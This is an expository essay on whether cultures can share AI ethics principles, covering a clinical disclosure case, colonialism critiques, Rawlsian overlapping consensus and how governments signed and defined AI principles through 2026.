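Suppose a 70-year-old widow has a scan after weeks of stomach pain, and the hospital's AI system finds advanced pancreatic cancer. The system can send the result to her phone immediately, or it can first alert her son, who lives with her and is her contact in the hospital's records. She has never said which she would prefer. The table applies each outlook to her case.

| Outlook | A reason to tell her first | A reason to tell her son first |
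|---|---|---|
| Individual rights | She needs the facts to decide about treatment and plan her last months. | None, unless she has authorised it. |
| Confucian | She may have duties to complete, such as making peace with her sister. | Caring for her is part of his role, and he can be with her when she hears. |
| Ubuntu | Keeping a secret from her would separate her from the people she lives among. | Her illness affects the whole household, which can prepare to support her. |
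| Buddhist | She can prepare for death, and others should not deceive her. | Hearing the news alone and suddenly could add to her suffering. |

The outlooks differ most over what to do when the patient has said nothing. A defender of individual rights has a clear rule to tell only her. A Confucian or an Ubuntu thinker could reasonably begin with the son, and someone who follows Hongladarom would first look at what local families do and how that affects patients. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a 2026 article on clinical AI in Africa, argues that a technically excellent recommendation may be ethically inadequate if it ignores a patient's family obligations, religious commitments or social circumstances.

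They also differ if the widow says, "Tell me, and don't tell my son." A defender of individual rights would treat her request as decisive. The others have a reason to hesitate, especially if the son is about to take a job abroad. They might still keep her secret, but they would have to weigh his claim, and the doctor might press her to change her mind.

The disagreement nearly disappears in other versions of the case. If she asks the hospital to tell her son and spare her the details, a defender of individual rights can accept this, because she has used her right to decide. If she asks directly whether she has cancer and her son wants the doctor to lie, all four outlooks give strong reasons to tell her the truth. Wong points out that Confucian harmony excludes unprincipled compromise, and a lie that leaves a dying woman unable to settle her affairs seems to be that kind of compromise.

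The hospital could avoid much of the problem by using a registration form to ask patients who should hear bad news. But asking the patient alone treats the decision as hers, when her family might expect to make it together. If they fill in the form together, she may give way to her children against her real wishes. The hospital has to choose which of these mistakes to risk.

The traditions are closer on the use of AI itself. At the Hong Kong conference, Ruiping Fan gave Confucian reasons for having physicians work with AI rather than be replaced by it, and added that these reasons need not differ from those of other moral traditions. Like a doctor, today's chatbots can tactfully ask the widow how much she wants to know before saying more, so tact alone does not justify keeping the doctor. A Confucian can also argue that being a doctor is a role with duties, and a defender of rights can argue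 that the widow needs someone who answers for mistakes.

### The charge of colonialism

If the principles have different meanings, spreading one version may harm people who hold another. Critics call this a form of colonialism, and part of their charge concerns who writes the rules. *Whose responsibility?*, a 2026 review of African work on responsible AI, argues that institutions and scholars in rich countries have by default assumed the authority to define responsibility, and calls this default a colonial inheritance. The lack of African documents in Jobin and colleagues' sample partly fits this complaint.

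In *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, Tiribelli (2026) argues that the content of mainstream principles rests mainly on Western ideas of personhood and therefore fails to address harms to Indigenous peoples. Wong similarly worried at the Hong Kong conference that most debates about "trustworthy AI" assume trust means the same thing everywhere, so Western governments could impose their values without anyone noticing. Wong proposed reinterpreting the phrase through the Confucian ideas of trust (*xin*) and sincerity (*cheng*).

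The charge is also about power. Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022) reports Mhlambi's argument that AI has a colonizing effect on the world. A country that buys its AI systems from abroad also gets their makers' choices. For example, if a hospital's program can send results only to the patient, a local doctor who would rather speak to the family first has to work around it.

These complaints have different remedies. Inviting more African and Asian authors would address the complaint about who writes the rules, even if the new authors chose the same principles, but it would not reduce dependence on foreign software. Whether outsiders imposed a principle or local people wrote it also does not settle whether the principle is right.

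The charge is also weaker if it treats individual rights as foreign to colonised peoples, because many of them demanded such rights from their rulers. In 1943 the African National Congress adopted *Africans' Claims in South Africa*, whose bill of rights called for equal justice in the courts and freedom of movement. It also demanded that the state recognise the inviolability of the home as a right of every family and stop police raids on people's homes. These demands claimed privacy for families as well as individuals against a colonial kind of state.

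### Human rights as a common standard

The usual reply to cultural difference is to base AI ethics on human rights, which are supposed to hold for everyone and which nearly all governments have endorsed in some form. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, for example, begins its list of values with human rights, fundamental freedoms and human dignity. The Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh examines this reply in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (2025). He thinks cultural difference is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, because governments that see global rules as a new imperialism may block their enforcement.

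Coeckelbergh, drawing on Wong's later work, finds this insufficient. Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda, people interpret the same rights in conflicting ways, and cultures that stress community may not regard individual rights as important. A more general idea such as "dignity" does not solve the problem either. Coeckelbergh and other philosophers have criticised its use in AI ethics because people have used it both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly. Supporters might say that a robot spares an old man the embarrassment of having a stranger wash him, while opponents might say that it leaves him without human company.

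A concept can still be useful when both sides of an argument appeal to it. Lawyers on both sides of a trial appeal to justice, and courts still decide cases. But these arguments show that agreeing on dignity resolves few disputes until someone has the authority to interpret it. National courts have that authority within their own countries, but no court has it for AI worldwide.

Coeckelbergh is also unwilling to conclude that anything is acceptable, and writes that cultural differences "should not be used as an excuse". People everywhere share some needs, and AI can worsen discrimination in any country, even if the victims differ. Coeckelbergh is drawn to the ethical pluralism of Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, two philosophers of information technology. They want people from different cultures to find common ground through continuing dialogue instead of fixing it in advance. Human rights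 could be part of the result, alongside other values. Coeckelbergh adds an idea from the American philosopher John Dewey, who saw ethics as experimentation. Since nobody has much experience with AI, societies that try different approaches can learn from one another.

Dialogue, however, requires that everyone be able to speak and that the others listen with respect. A village elder who thinks young women should stay silent would reject those terms. Pluralists therefore have to insist on at least one principle that some participants do not share, which makes their position closer to a modest universalism than it first appears.

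Coeckelbergh worries more about politics. The United States and the European Union appeal to human rights in their rivalry with China, while China stresses social stability and rejects Western approaches. Amid this rivalry, a government may present a strategic interest as a cultural value. In case moral dialogue fails, Coeckelbergh suggests a more modest argument, drawn from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, that states should accept some minimal rules for AI because all of them would be worse off without any.

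Coeckelbergh's third challenge goes beyond the choice between individuals and communities, because both are usually human. The Māori of New Zealand see rivers, mountains and forests as part of one interconnected life, and the country's law now treats the Whanganui River as a person. A list of principles that covered Confucian families and African villages could still leave out the harm done by a data centre that drains a river.

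### Who speaks for a culture

The most serious objections to the view concern whether a tradition shows what its supposed followers believe. In the 1990s, leaders such as Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew maintained that Asians valued order and discipline above political freedom. The economist Amartya Sen replied in the lecture *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that Asia, which contains more than half of humanity, has no set of values that separates all its people from everyone else. Its traditions also include defenders of freedom and tolerance. The Indian emperor Ashoka promoted religious tolerance in the third century BC, as did the emperor Akbar in the 1590s, when the Inquisition was still persecuting heretics in Europe. Confucius told a follower to tell his ruler the truth even if it gave offence. Western tradition also includes authoritarians, such as Plato.

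Sen's point also applies to AI. A government that puts face-recognition cameras outside a journalist's home can claim that its people care little about privacy, or that they value a protective state more. *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (Wong, 2020) warns against both excuses. Some real cases are harder to judge. *AI for Social Good, AI for Datong* (Wong, 2021) describes how the Chinese government and technology companies actively shape people's lives in the name of "Tech for Good". An app that limits children's gaming time at night may be welcome help or unwanted control, and officials' descriptions of Chinese culture do not settle which it is.

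Members of a tradition also disagree among themselves. Wong says it may be better to speak of "many Confucianisms" than of one. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* objects to treating Ubuntu as the only African contribution to bioethics, because many African thinkers have drawn instead on movement and encounters with other peoples. Some African writers fear that talk of relationships could weaken Africans' individual claims to their data and so help companies take it. Relational ideas also have Western supporters, which is why the University of Cape Town puts feminist ethics beside Ubuntu. Some of the apparent clash between cultures may therefore be a dispute between moral theories that each have supporters in every country.

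Customs can also change quickly. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that about 90 per cent of doctors at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues repeated the survey at another American hospital in the late 1970s, 97 per cent preferred to tell them. Telling the widow first is now standard practice in the United States, but her mother's doctor might well have told the family instead.

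Defenders of the view can accept all of this. Wong, Mhlambi and Hongladarom offer arguments that anyone may adopt and that do not depend on how many Chinese, Africans or Thais agree. Wong explicitly denies that Confucians rank the community above the individual, since they do not separate the two sharply. A tradition can also supply the best criticism of rulers who invoke it. Harmony in Wong's sense requires people to differ, so a government that silences its critics produces sameness rather than harmony. Wong responds to the misuse of culture by including cultural values in the human rights approach, because an account of rights that ignores them is incomplete and may not work outside the West.

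Asking the people who could be harmed helps to tell a real cultural difference from an excuse. If patients who know their options, and can safely refuse, still want their families to hear bad news first, a foreign regulator has little reason to object. But the silence of the journalist's neighbours is not evidence that they approve of the cameras if they would lose their jobs for complaining.

Another objection is that cultures may disagree more about the priority of the principles than about their meaning. The Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) notes that no government publicly opposes all human rights, and that governments accused of killing or enslaving people rarely defend themselves by appealing to culture. Beyond such basic rights, cultures often differ over which rights come first rather than what the rights are. The diagnosis case partly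 fits this description. The son and the regulator may both understand privacy as control over who learns of an illness, and disagree only about whether it outweighs a family's duty of care. The DNA example does not fit, because the disagreement is about whose privacy is at stake.

The writings of philosophers cannot show how common either kind of disagreement is, because a treatise on harmony, for example, is poor evidence of what patients in Chengdu want. The definitions that governments write into law are better evidence, as are the priorities that Chinese and other respondents reveal when they have to choose.

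## The view that cultures can accept the same principles for different reasons

Two people can support the same rule for different reasons, even if they never agree about the basis of ethics. Suppose a city's housing office uses a program to rank families waiting for public flats. The council is voting on a transparency rule that would make the office tell each applicant the main reasons for their place in the queue. One councillor supports the rule for the sake of individual autonomy, because applicants cannot sensibly decide whether to appeal, wait or leave the city if they do not know what is holding them back. Another supports it because they believe officials have a duty to give an honest account of the power they use on other people's behalf.

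Several philosophers think that people from different cultures can agree in this way. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Reasonable people disagree about deep moral and religious questions, and will go on disagreeing.
2. Several of their outlooks nevertheless support the same principle, each for its own reasons.
3. To live under shared rules, people have to agree on the principle but not on the reasons for it.
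4. Therefore, people with different outlooks can share rules.

Someone who accepts this argument can also accept that Confucians, Ubuntu thinkers and Western liberals understand persons differently. But the argument fails if different reasons always give a principle a different meaning, because people would then agree only on the principle's wording.

### Four versions of the idea

The best-known version comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he asks how a democracy can stay united when its citizens disagree about religion and the purpose of life. He thinks such disagreement is permanent in a free society, because only an oppressive state could keep everyone loyal to one doctrine. He therefore argues that citizens should look for principles of justice that cover only their main political, social and economic institutions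 and do not depend on any one religion or philosophy.

Rawls imagines three citizens who accept the same principles. One belongs to a religion that teaches that faith must be free. Another follows Immanuel Kant or John Stuart Mill, who valued autonomy and individuality in all of life. The third has no complete moral theory, but thinks the values of fair cooperation normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* describes the shared principles as a "module" that fits into many worldviews.

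The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is interested in how judges with different theories decide cases. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) describes three kinds of "incompletely theorized agreement". People may agree on a general principle but not on what it requires, as when they all condemn murder but disagree about abortion. They may agree on a mid-level principle, such as a ban on racial discrimination, but not on the theory behind it or on hard cases such as affirmative action. Or they may agree on the outcome of a case and a modest reason for it. For example, judges can agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense and that a certain driver broke it without having much of a theory of punishment. Sunstein cares most about agreement on outcomes, which he contrasts with Rawls's interest in people who disagree about particulars but can agree on abstractions.

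Rawls and Sunstein both write about people who share a state. In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (1996) asks whether whole civilisations could reach a similar agreement. He hopes they could agree on norms of conduct while "disagreeing on why they were the right norms". He quotes the French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who was certain in 1949 that only his own justification of human rights was sound, but could still agree on the rights with people equally certain of a different one.

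Taylor separates a norm from the legal form and the philosophy that Western countries usually attach to it. Many societies have protected certain freedoms of their members. Western law makes such a protection a right that belongs to a person, who can in principle waive it and has a role in enforcing it. Western philosophy adds that society rests on the consent of individuals. Taylor thinks a country could adopt the legal form without the philosophy, or the reverse, though he suspects both would have to change in the process. The philosopher Tim Connolly, in a post on the blog *Warp, Weft, and Way*, gives Taylor's example of Thai reformers who base rights on Buddhism. Buddhists believe in non-violence and hold that individuals are responsible for their own enlightenment, and both beliefs give reasons not to coerce people.

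The American philosopher Michael Walzer thinks people already share a minimal morality and do not have to construct one. In *Thick and Thin* (1994; new edition 2019), he recalls watching people on television march through Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He understood the signs at once, although the marchers' history was not his own. Walzer calls the full morality of a particular society "thick" because it includes local history and meanings. A "thin" morality consists of the features that many thick ones have in common, such as opposition to tyranny. It can make a foreigner want to join the march in Prague, but the Czechs cannot work out from it how to run their hospitals.

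The table applies the four versions to the housing office.

| Version | What people agree on | What they can go on disputing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | Principles of justice for the institutions they share | Religion and the purpose of life | Citizens write a duty to give reasons into their constitution. |
| Sunstein | The outcome of a case and a modest reason for it | General theories of justice | Two judges order the office to explain why it moved one family down 200 places. |
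| Taylor | Norms of conduct | Philosophy, and perhaps the legal form | Two countries require reasons, but applicants can sue in one and only an inspector can act in the other. |
| Walzer | A minimum that many moralities have in common | Most questions about who should get what | Foreigners condemn an office that lies about the queue, but take no view on who should come first. |

Walzer's view is the least useful for setting worldwide rules for AI, because the minimal morality he thinks cultures share mostly rules out gross wrongs. Rawls gives the most detailed principles, but only for people who already share democratic institutions. Taylor's version fits the problem best, because it concerns agreement between different civilisations and leaves each free to enforce a norm in its own way.

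### How the idea entered AI ethics

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied Rawls's idea to the question of which values AI systems should follow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he argues that even people who had discovered the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else of it, and that building AI on it anyway would impose their values on others. He therefore looks for fair ways to choose principles, and compares three.

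Developers could start from principles that already have an **overlapping consensus**. Human rights are a strong candidate, since people support them for different reasons: because life is sacred, because citizens have a contract with the state, or because such rights reduce suffering. But according to Gabriel, rights not to be harmed have wide support but give little guidance about what an AI system should aim for, while rights to goods and services would give more guidance but are less widely accepted.

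The **veil of ignorance** is Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Behind the veil, the councillors would not know whether they would be officials or applicants. Gabriel expects people in this position to choose safety and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests that they might want human control and oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. But this agreement is hypothetical, and a believer who thinks God has settled a question may see no reason to set that belief aside.

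**Social choice** theory is about adding up people's actual views, for example by voting. Majorities can go round in circles, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century. Suppose three equally large communities rank three principles:

| Community | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transparency | Privacy | Safety |
| B | Privacy | Safety | Transparency |
| C | Safety | Transparency | Privacy |

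Communities A and C prefer transparency to privacy, A and B prefer privacy to safety, and B and C prefer safety to transparency. Whichever principle comes first, two of the three communities would prefer another. Gabriel adds that later economists, starting with Kenneth Arrow, proved that any rule for combining such rankings violates at least one very mild condition of reasonableness.

In 2020 Gabriel thought it might be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI. He welcomes different reasons for a principle, but sees a problem in disagreement about its meaning, scope or implementation. A real consensus would have to include people from many cultures, give concrete guidance, and last once people had seen the principles in practice. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling put more weight on procedure in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They argue that developers must be able to justify AI systems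 to the people those systems affect, and should align the systems with principles that come from a fair process.

Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) apply similar ideas to relations between East Asia and the West. They argue that people often underestimate how much misunderstanding undermines trust, relative to fundamental disagreement. In its 2017 AI plan, for instance, China aimed to become "a primary AI innovation center", but some translators wrote "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chairman, then took this as a plan to dominate the industry. Many Western commentators also believed that China gave each of its 1.4 billion citizens a single social credit score, when the system was a collection of separate schemes. These examples show that serious misunderstandings happen, but not how much of the mistrust they cause.

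ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommend addressing the remaining disagreements by looking for practical rules that people can support for different moral reasons. They cite the treaty that bans nuclear weapons as proof that states can agree without sharing an ethical theory. It is a weak example because no state with nuclear weapons has joined, so no member had to give any up. The agreement to protect the ozone layer is a better example because every member of the United Nations has ratified it, including the countries that manufactured the harmful gases. But these countries all wanted to avoid skin cancer and damaged crops, so the agreement may show common interests more than a moral consensus.

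### Whether deep disagreement will last

Rawls argues that disagreement lasts because the deepest questions are hard and because people's upbringing, class and work lead them to weigh the considerations differently. Even people who think carefully and in good faith can therefore reach different answers. The long history of religious disagreement in free countries supports this explanation, although it cannot show that people will disagree forever.

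Some people expect that better reasoning, perhaps with the help of AI, will eventually lead everyone to the same moral truths. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) compares this expectation to the parallel axiom in geometry, which mathematicians can keep or replace and still get a consistent geometry. Similarly, people can build a consistent theory of AI ethics with or without this expectation. The paper recommends doing without it.

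The case for shared rules does not depend on who is right about this, because people who came to agree on everything would find it even easier to share rules. The meaning of "reasonable" matters more. For Rawls, reasonable people are willing to live by terms that others can accept and do not force their own doctrine on anyone. If the argument covers only such people, it assumes much of the goodwill it needs. It then leaves out a government that thinks it has a duty to impose its own outlook, or a company that wants no rules at all. How many people and governments are reasonable in this sense is a question of fact that philosophers cannot answer by refining the definition.

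### Whether different outlooks support the same principle

A tradition can find its own reasons for a principle it once opposed, as the Catholic Church did with religious freedom. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the idea that everyone is free to choose a religion by the light of reason. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom, and based it on human dignity as known through both revelation and reason, so Catholics did not have to adopt a liberal philosophy to accept the right.

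A sceptic can reply that large traditions contain passages in favour of almost anything. One commenter on Connolly's post objects that anyone can "cherry-pick" ideas from another culture to support a conclusion chosen in advance. A Western scholar who found one old story about an honest magistrate, for example, would not have shown that a whole tradition favours transparent AI. The evidence would be stronger if people who live by the tradition accepted the scholar's reasoning, even when transparency embarrassed their own officials.

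Rawls makes the requirement easier to meet by observing that most people do not derive their political principles from a complete theory. Their religious and moral beliefs are loose enough to leave room for principles they support for other reasons. A devout housing officer may favour transparency because it has reduced bribery, and may never have asked whether scripture requires it. Rawls thinks that someone who later finds a conflict may well revise the religious belief and keep the principle. An overlapping consensus therefore requires outlooks that are compatible with the principle, but does not require philosophers to derive the principle from each of them.

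An overlapping consensus on a principle does not show that the principle is right. Connolly reports the objection that a consensus shows only what certain traditions accept at a certain time. In the discussion he adds that the major religions may once have agreed on practices that oppressed women. A commenter answers that when several people measure a tower in different ways, one by trigonometry and another with a rope and a balloon, their agreement makes the result more believable. Connolly replies that people can also measure a tower badly, and that the parties to an overlapping consensus still reject one another's methods.

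The comparison with the tower would be stronger if the cultures had reached their conclusions independently, and the history of AI guidelines gives reason to doubt that they did. But the argument for shared rules doesn't require independence. The councillors want a rule they can both accept, and each can still believe that only their own reason proves it right.

### Where the reasons for transparency come apart

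The same rule may have different limits for people who hold it for different reasons. Taylor's remark that people can waive their rights suggests a test. Suppose the housing office offers to process applicants' forms a week sooner if they tick a box to give up their explanation.

The councillor who values autonomy thinks the explanation belongs to the applicant, who may give it up for something she wants more. The councillor who believes in the duties of office can object that officials also owe the public and their superiors an account of their conduct, so the applicant cannot release them from the whole duty. Both councillors voted for transparency, but they disagree about whether the box is allowed.

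The disagreement has practical consequences. Suppose a fault in the program takes points away from 20 families, and each family that reads its explanation has a one-in-ten chance of noticing. If all 20 read theirs, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.88, or 88 per cent.

If 18 of the 20 have ticked the box, only two read an explanation, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.9<sup>2</sup> = 0.19, or 19 per cent.

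Each family's choice looks harmless, but the choices together leave the fault in place. The councillor who values autonomy may therefore still want to restrict the box, because the families who did not tick it also need to be able to plan their lives.

Both councillors could accept a better rule, under which the office writes an explanation for everyone, keeps a copy for inspectors, and lets applicants decide whether to read theirs. This works because the duties of office require a written account and respect for autonomy permits one. Differences in reasons are often manageable when one outlook requires something the other allows.

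Differences between outlooks are harder to manage when one requires what the other forbids. To prove that officials are not favouring their relatives, a public office might publish its whole queue of applicants, with every family's name, income and illnesses. Local officials in China have long posted the names of households that receive the minimum living allowance, partly so that neighbours can report anyone who does not qualify. Someone who believes in the duties of office could defend such lists as transparent, while someone who values autonomy could object that applicants have lost control of their own information. Removing the names would protect the families, but neighbours could no longer spot an official's relatives on the list.

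The two reasons can also apply to different organisations. A dating app that ranks its users holds no public office, so the duties of office may not require it to explain its rankings. But its users still have lives to plan, so autonomy gives them a claim to know why the app ranks them low. Two countries could therefore pass the same law on transparency in government for different reasons, and then disagree about whether to extend it to private firms.

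### Whether the agreement is too thin to decide cases

People can avoid such conflicts by agreeing on a vaguer principle, but it may settle nothing. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues discuss a version of this objection from Wong, who warned in a 2009 paper that norms designed to fit every justification risk losing all moral content. "Be transparent" has this problem if one housing office can satisfy it with a full explanation and another with a notice saying only that a computer ranked the applicant.

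Whoever applies a vague principle has to decide what it means. Sunstein notes that legislators often agree to demand "reasonable" or "feasible" regulation and leave the details to people who had no part in the agreement. Developers of language models do something similar when they pay annotators to judge which of two answers better fits a set of principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges, because both have to interpret abstract principles that are ambiguous and can conflict. An annotator who cares most about reducing patients' anxiety may choose a different answer from one who cares most about full disclosure. The paper measures annotators' freedom to interpret the principles in two datasets of their judgements, and concludes that current methods leave too much of this freedom unexamined. A company could then sincerely report that its model follows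 a shared list of principles, even though its annotators had in effect decided how to rank them.

Rawls calls an agreement on justice "worthless" unless people also agree on how to investigate and weigh evidence, because they could not otherwise tell whether anyone was keeping to it. Language models make this concern pressing for transparency, because a model can write a fluent and believable reason for a family's place in the queue that has nothing to do with how the program calculated it. People who agree that the office must give reasons also need an agreed way to check that the reasons are true.

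Sunstein's work suggests a reply. People who cannot agree on an abstraction can often agree on something more specific, so a thin principle can gain content from the cases they decide under it. The councillors might agree that the office must list the three factors that cost an applicant the most points, that "A computer ranked you" is not a reason, and that inspectors may test the program with made-up families. None of these decisions requires a theory of autonomy or of office. After enough such decisions, "transparency" would mean something fairly definite in that city.

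This reply works well within one legal system, where later judges can follow earlier ones. Across borders, each country may decide its own cases and interpret the principle differently. International technical standards could provide some of the same consistency, but only if countries adopt the same ones. As the argument for shared rules claims, none of this requires countries to agree on their reasons, but agreeing on the principle is not enough by itself.

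### From one democracy to the world

Rawls designed his argument for the citizens of one constitutional democracy rather than for the whole world. These citizens have grown up with the same institutions and can draw on ideas already present in their constitution and court decisions. He also accepted Kant's view that a world state would either be oppressive or suffer constant civil strife. People in Chile and Vietnam do not share a constitution, a court or a long history of debating public questions together.

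Some countries also make it hard to find out what people accept. Donald Emmerson attended the Bangkok workshop where Taylor presented his paper. According to the Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), he cautioned that Taylor's idea comes from a liberal democratic setting, and that people in authoritarian states have much less room to reach such a consensus.

Gabriel gives three reasons to look for worldwide principles anyway. Some societies have principles of justice that allow oppression. Groups with different but decent principles still come into conflict. And AI, like the internet, may be hard to divide into national versions. These are good reasons to want a worldwide consensus, but they do not show that one can be reached.

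Taylor's better reply is that countries need to agree on much less than citizens do. They need common norms for particular kinds of conduct, not a common theory of the state. Rawls took a similar step in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which proposes principles for relations between liberal societies and non-liberal ones he considered decent. Its list of human rights is shorter than the list of rights he thought citizens of a democracy should have. Including more societies means the agreement covers less, which brings back the problem of thinness. For AI, governments might usefully agree on a few matters, such as reporting serious accidents, long before they could agree on how a housing office should treat its applicants.

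### Whether the agreement is only a truce

People may also follow a principle only because they are not strong enough to ignore it. Rawls calls this a modus vivendi and compares it to a treaty between rival states. Each state keeps the treaty while doing so serves its interests, and is ready to break it when circumstances change. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought rulers had a duty to suppress heresy. They tolerated each other where neither could win, but either side would have stopped if it had become dominant.

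In an overlapping consensus, by contrast, people accept the principle on moral grounds and keep to it even when they gain power. Rawls therefore tests an agreement by asking whether it would survive a shift in power. The housing office would pass this test if it still gave honest reasons after the council abolished the appeals court. Governments and AI companies are harder to test, because a country that is behind in AI has an interest in demanding openness from those ahead. Its support for transparency would be more convincing if it stayed open after taking the lead.

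A truce can become a consensus, and Rawls thinks this is roughly what happened with religious toleration. People first accepted it as the only alternative to endless war, but as cooperation succeeded, they came to trust one another and to value toleration for its own sake. He suggests that people find it hard to believe that those they have long cooperated with on fair terms are damned. Officials in a housing office might change in the same way. They might at first explain their decisions only to avoid lawsuits, then find that doing so helps them catch mistakes and calms angry applicants, and come to see it as part of doing the job well.

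However, Rawls expects this change to take generations, and AI is developing much faster. Participants also need good evidence that others are keeping the agreement, which is easier to get about an open church than about a secret AI project. For some purposes a truce may be enough. Two governments that distrust each other's values can still agree to keep AI out of nuclear launches, because each fears an accidental war. Such an agreement depends on their fear and on their ability to check each other, so they would have to renegotiate it if either condition changed.

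## Whether governments that sign the same principles apply them alike

Almost every government has endorsed at least one joint list of principles for AI. All 193 countries that belonged to UNESCO in November 2021 adopted its recommendation on AI ethics, and 89 countries have endorsed the declaration of a summit held in New Delhi in February 2026. But signing a declaration requires little of a government, and it may sign to please its neighbours. The rules governments write for their own agencies and companies are better evidence of how they interpret a principle.

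### What governments have signed

| Text | Date | Who joined | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation | May 2019, revised May 2024 | 46 countries and the EU by 2024 | Voluntary |
| UNESCO recommendation | November 2021 | All 193 members at the time | Voluntary |
| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | Signatories include the EU, the UK, the United States, Canada and Japan | Binds countries that ratify it |
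| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Dozens of countries, including China and India | Voluntary |
| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | 89 countries and two international organisations | Voluntary |

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard that governments agreed on. It has five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for human rights, democratic values and the law, which covers fairness and privacy; transparency; safety; and accountability. The 2024 revision added text on misinformation and on the need for people to be able to override, repair or shut down a system that misbehaves. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, welcomed principles drawn from the OECD's.

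In a report on how countries were carrying out the recommendation, the OECD (2024) found that 41 of the 46 countries had a national AI strategy. Together with the EU, they had reported 850 policy initiatives. These figures show that governments are active, but they are self-reported and do not show whether two countries with a policy on fairness mean the same thing by fairness.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the only treaty of the five. The Victorian Law Reform Commission lists dignity, equality, privacy and reliability among the treaty's principles. Countries that ratify the treaty can still apply it differently. Each may choose whether to impose its duties directly on private companies or deal with companies in some other way, and none has to apply it to national security.

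### Who stayed out, and why

At the AI Action Summit in Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which called for AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that US Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry. Vance also complained about what EU internet rules cost small companies and insisted that AI must stay free of ideological bias.

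The British government said that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and that it avoided harder questions about national security. But a government spokesman also said that Britain "agreed with much of" the text, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. Another spokesperson, quoted by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill for Reuters, said that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. Neither country objected to transparency or safety as such, so their refusal is poor evidence that they reject the principles.

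A year later both countries endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi, along with China, Russia and Iran. The declaration calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" but never mentions fairness, transparency, privacy or accountability. Most of it takes note of voluntary projects, such as a shared library of testing tools. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) points out that it contains no concrete commitments. Five days after the summit, 91 countries and organisations had endorsed the declaration, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) reports that about 118 countries took part, so some attended without endorsing it.

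Britain must have had other objections in Paris besides vagueness, because the New Delhi declaration is hardly more precise. The American record is also hard to explain by values. The United States signed the Council of Europe's treaty in September 2024, refused the Paris statement in February 2025 and endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. American culture barely changed in those seventeen months, but the country got a new president, and there was less in the New Delhi declaration for his government to object to.

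Some countries have not adopted a set of AI principles for reasons unrelated to AI. The United States did not adopt UNESCO's recommendation in 2021 because it had left the organisation at the end of 2018, citing unpaid dues, a need for reform and bias against Israel. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. UNESCO membership is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a country's culture values AI ethics.

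### How five allies define six principles

*The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)* (Probasco and Curlee, 2023), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, tests whether close allies mean the same things by the principles. The title refers to a character in the film *The Princess Bride* who tells a companion that a word he keeps using does not mean what he thinks it means.

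Probasco and Curlee collected high-level official guidance from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, marked every passage that explained a principle, and compared the explanations. Six principles appeared consistently.

| Principle | What the countries share | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A human answers for harm that an AI system causes. | Canada wants people able to intervene in high-impact systems. Japan gives responsibility to whoever can reduce the harm. Australia mentions compensation. |
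| Explainability | All but Japan expect the people affected to get an explanation. | Japan decides case by case. Australia includes the general public. The UK wants people to be able to discuss a decision with a competent human. |
| Fairness | All but Canada define it partly as avoiding discrimination. | Canada defines it by procedure. Only Japan lists protected categories, such as age, race and religion. |
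| Privacy | All five value it and refer to data protection rules. | Only the United States links it to intellectual property. Only the UK tells developers to keep personal data to a minimum. |
| Security | All five treat it as a matter of managing risk. | Australia, the UK and the United States mention deliberate attacks. Canada and Japan do not. |
| Transparency | People should know when they are dealing with AI. | Canada does not require a notice for decisions whose effects are brief and reversible. |

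Such differences could matter for fairness, for example. Canadian officials must be impartial, hear the applicant and give reasons. A program for awarding disability benefits might make equally accurate decisions for men and women and for every ethnic group, even though nobody reads applicants' replies. A regulator who looked only for discrimination might approve it, but a Canadian regulator would have to object.

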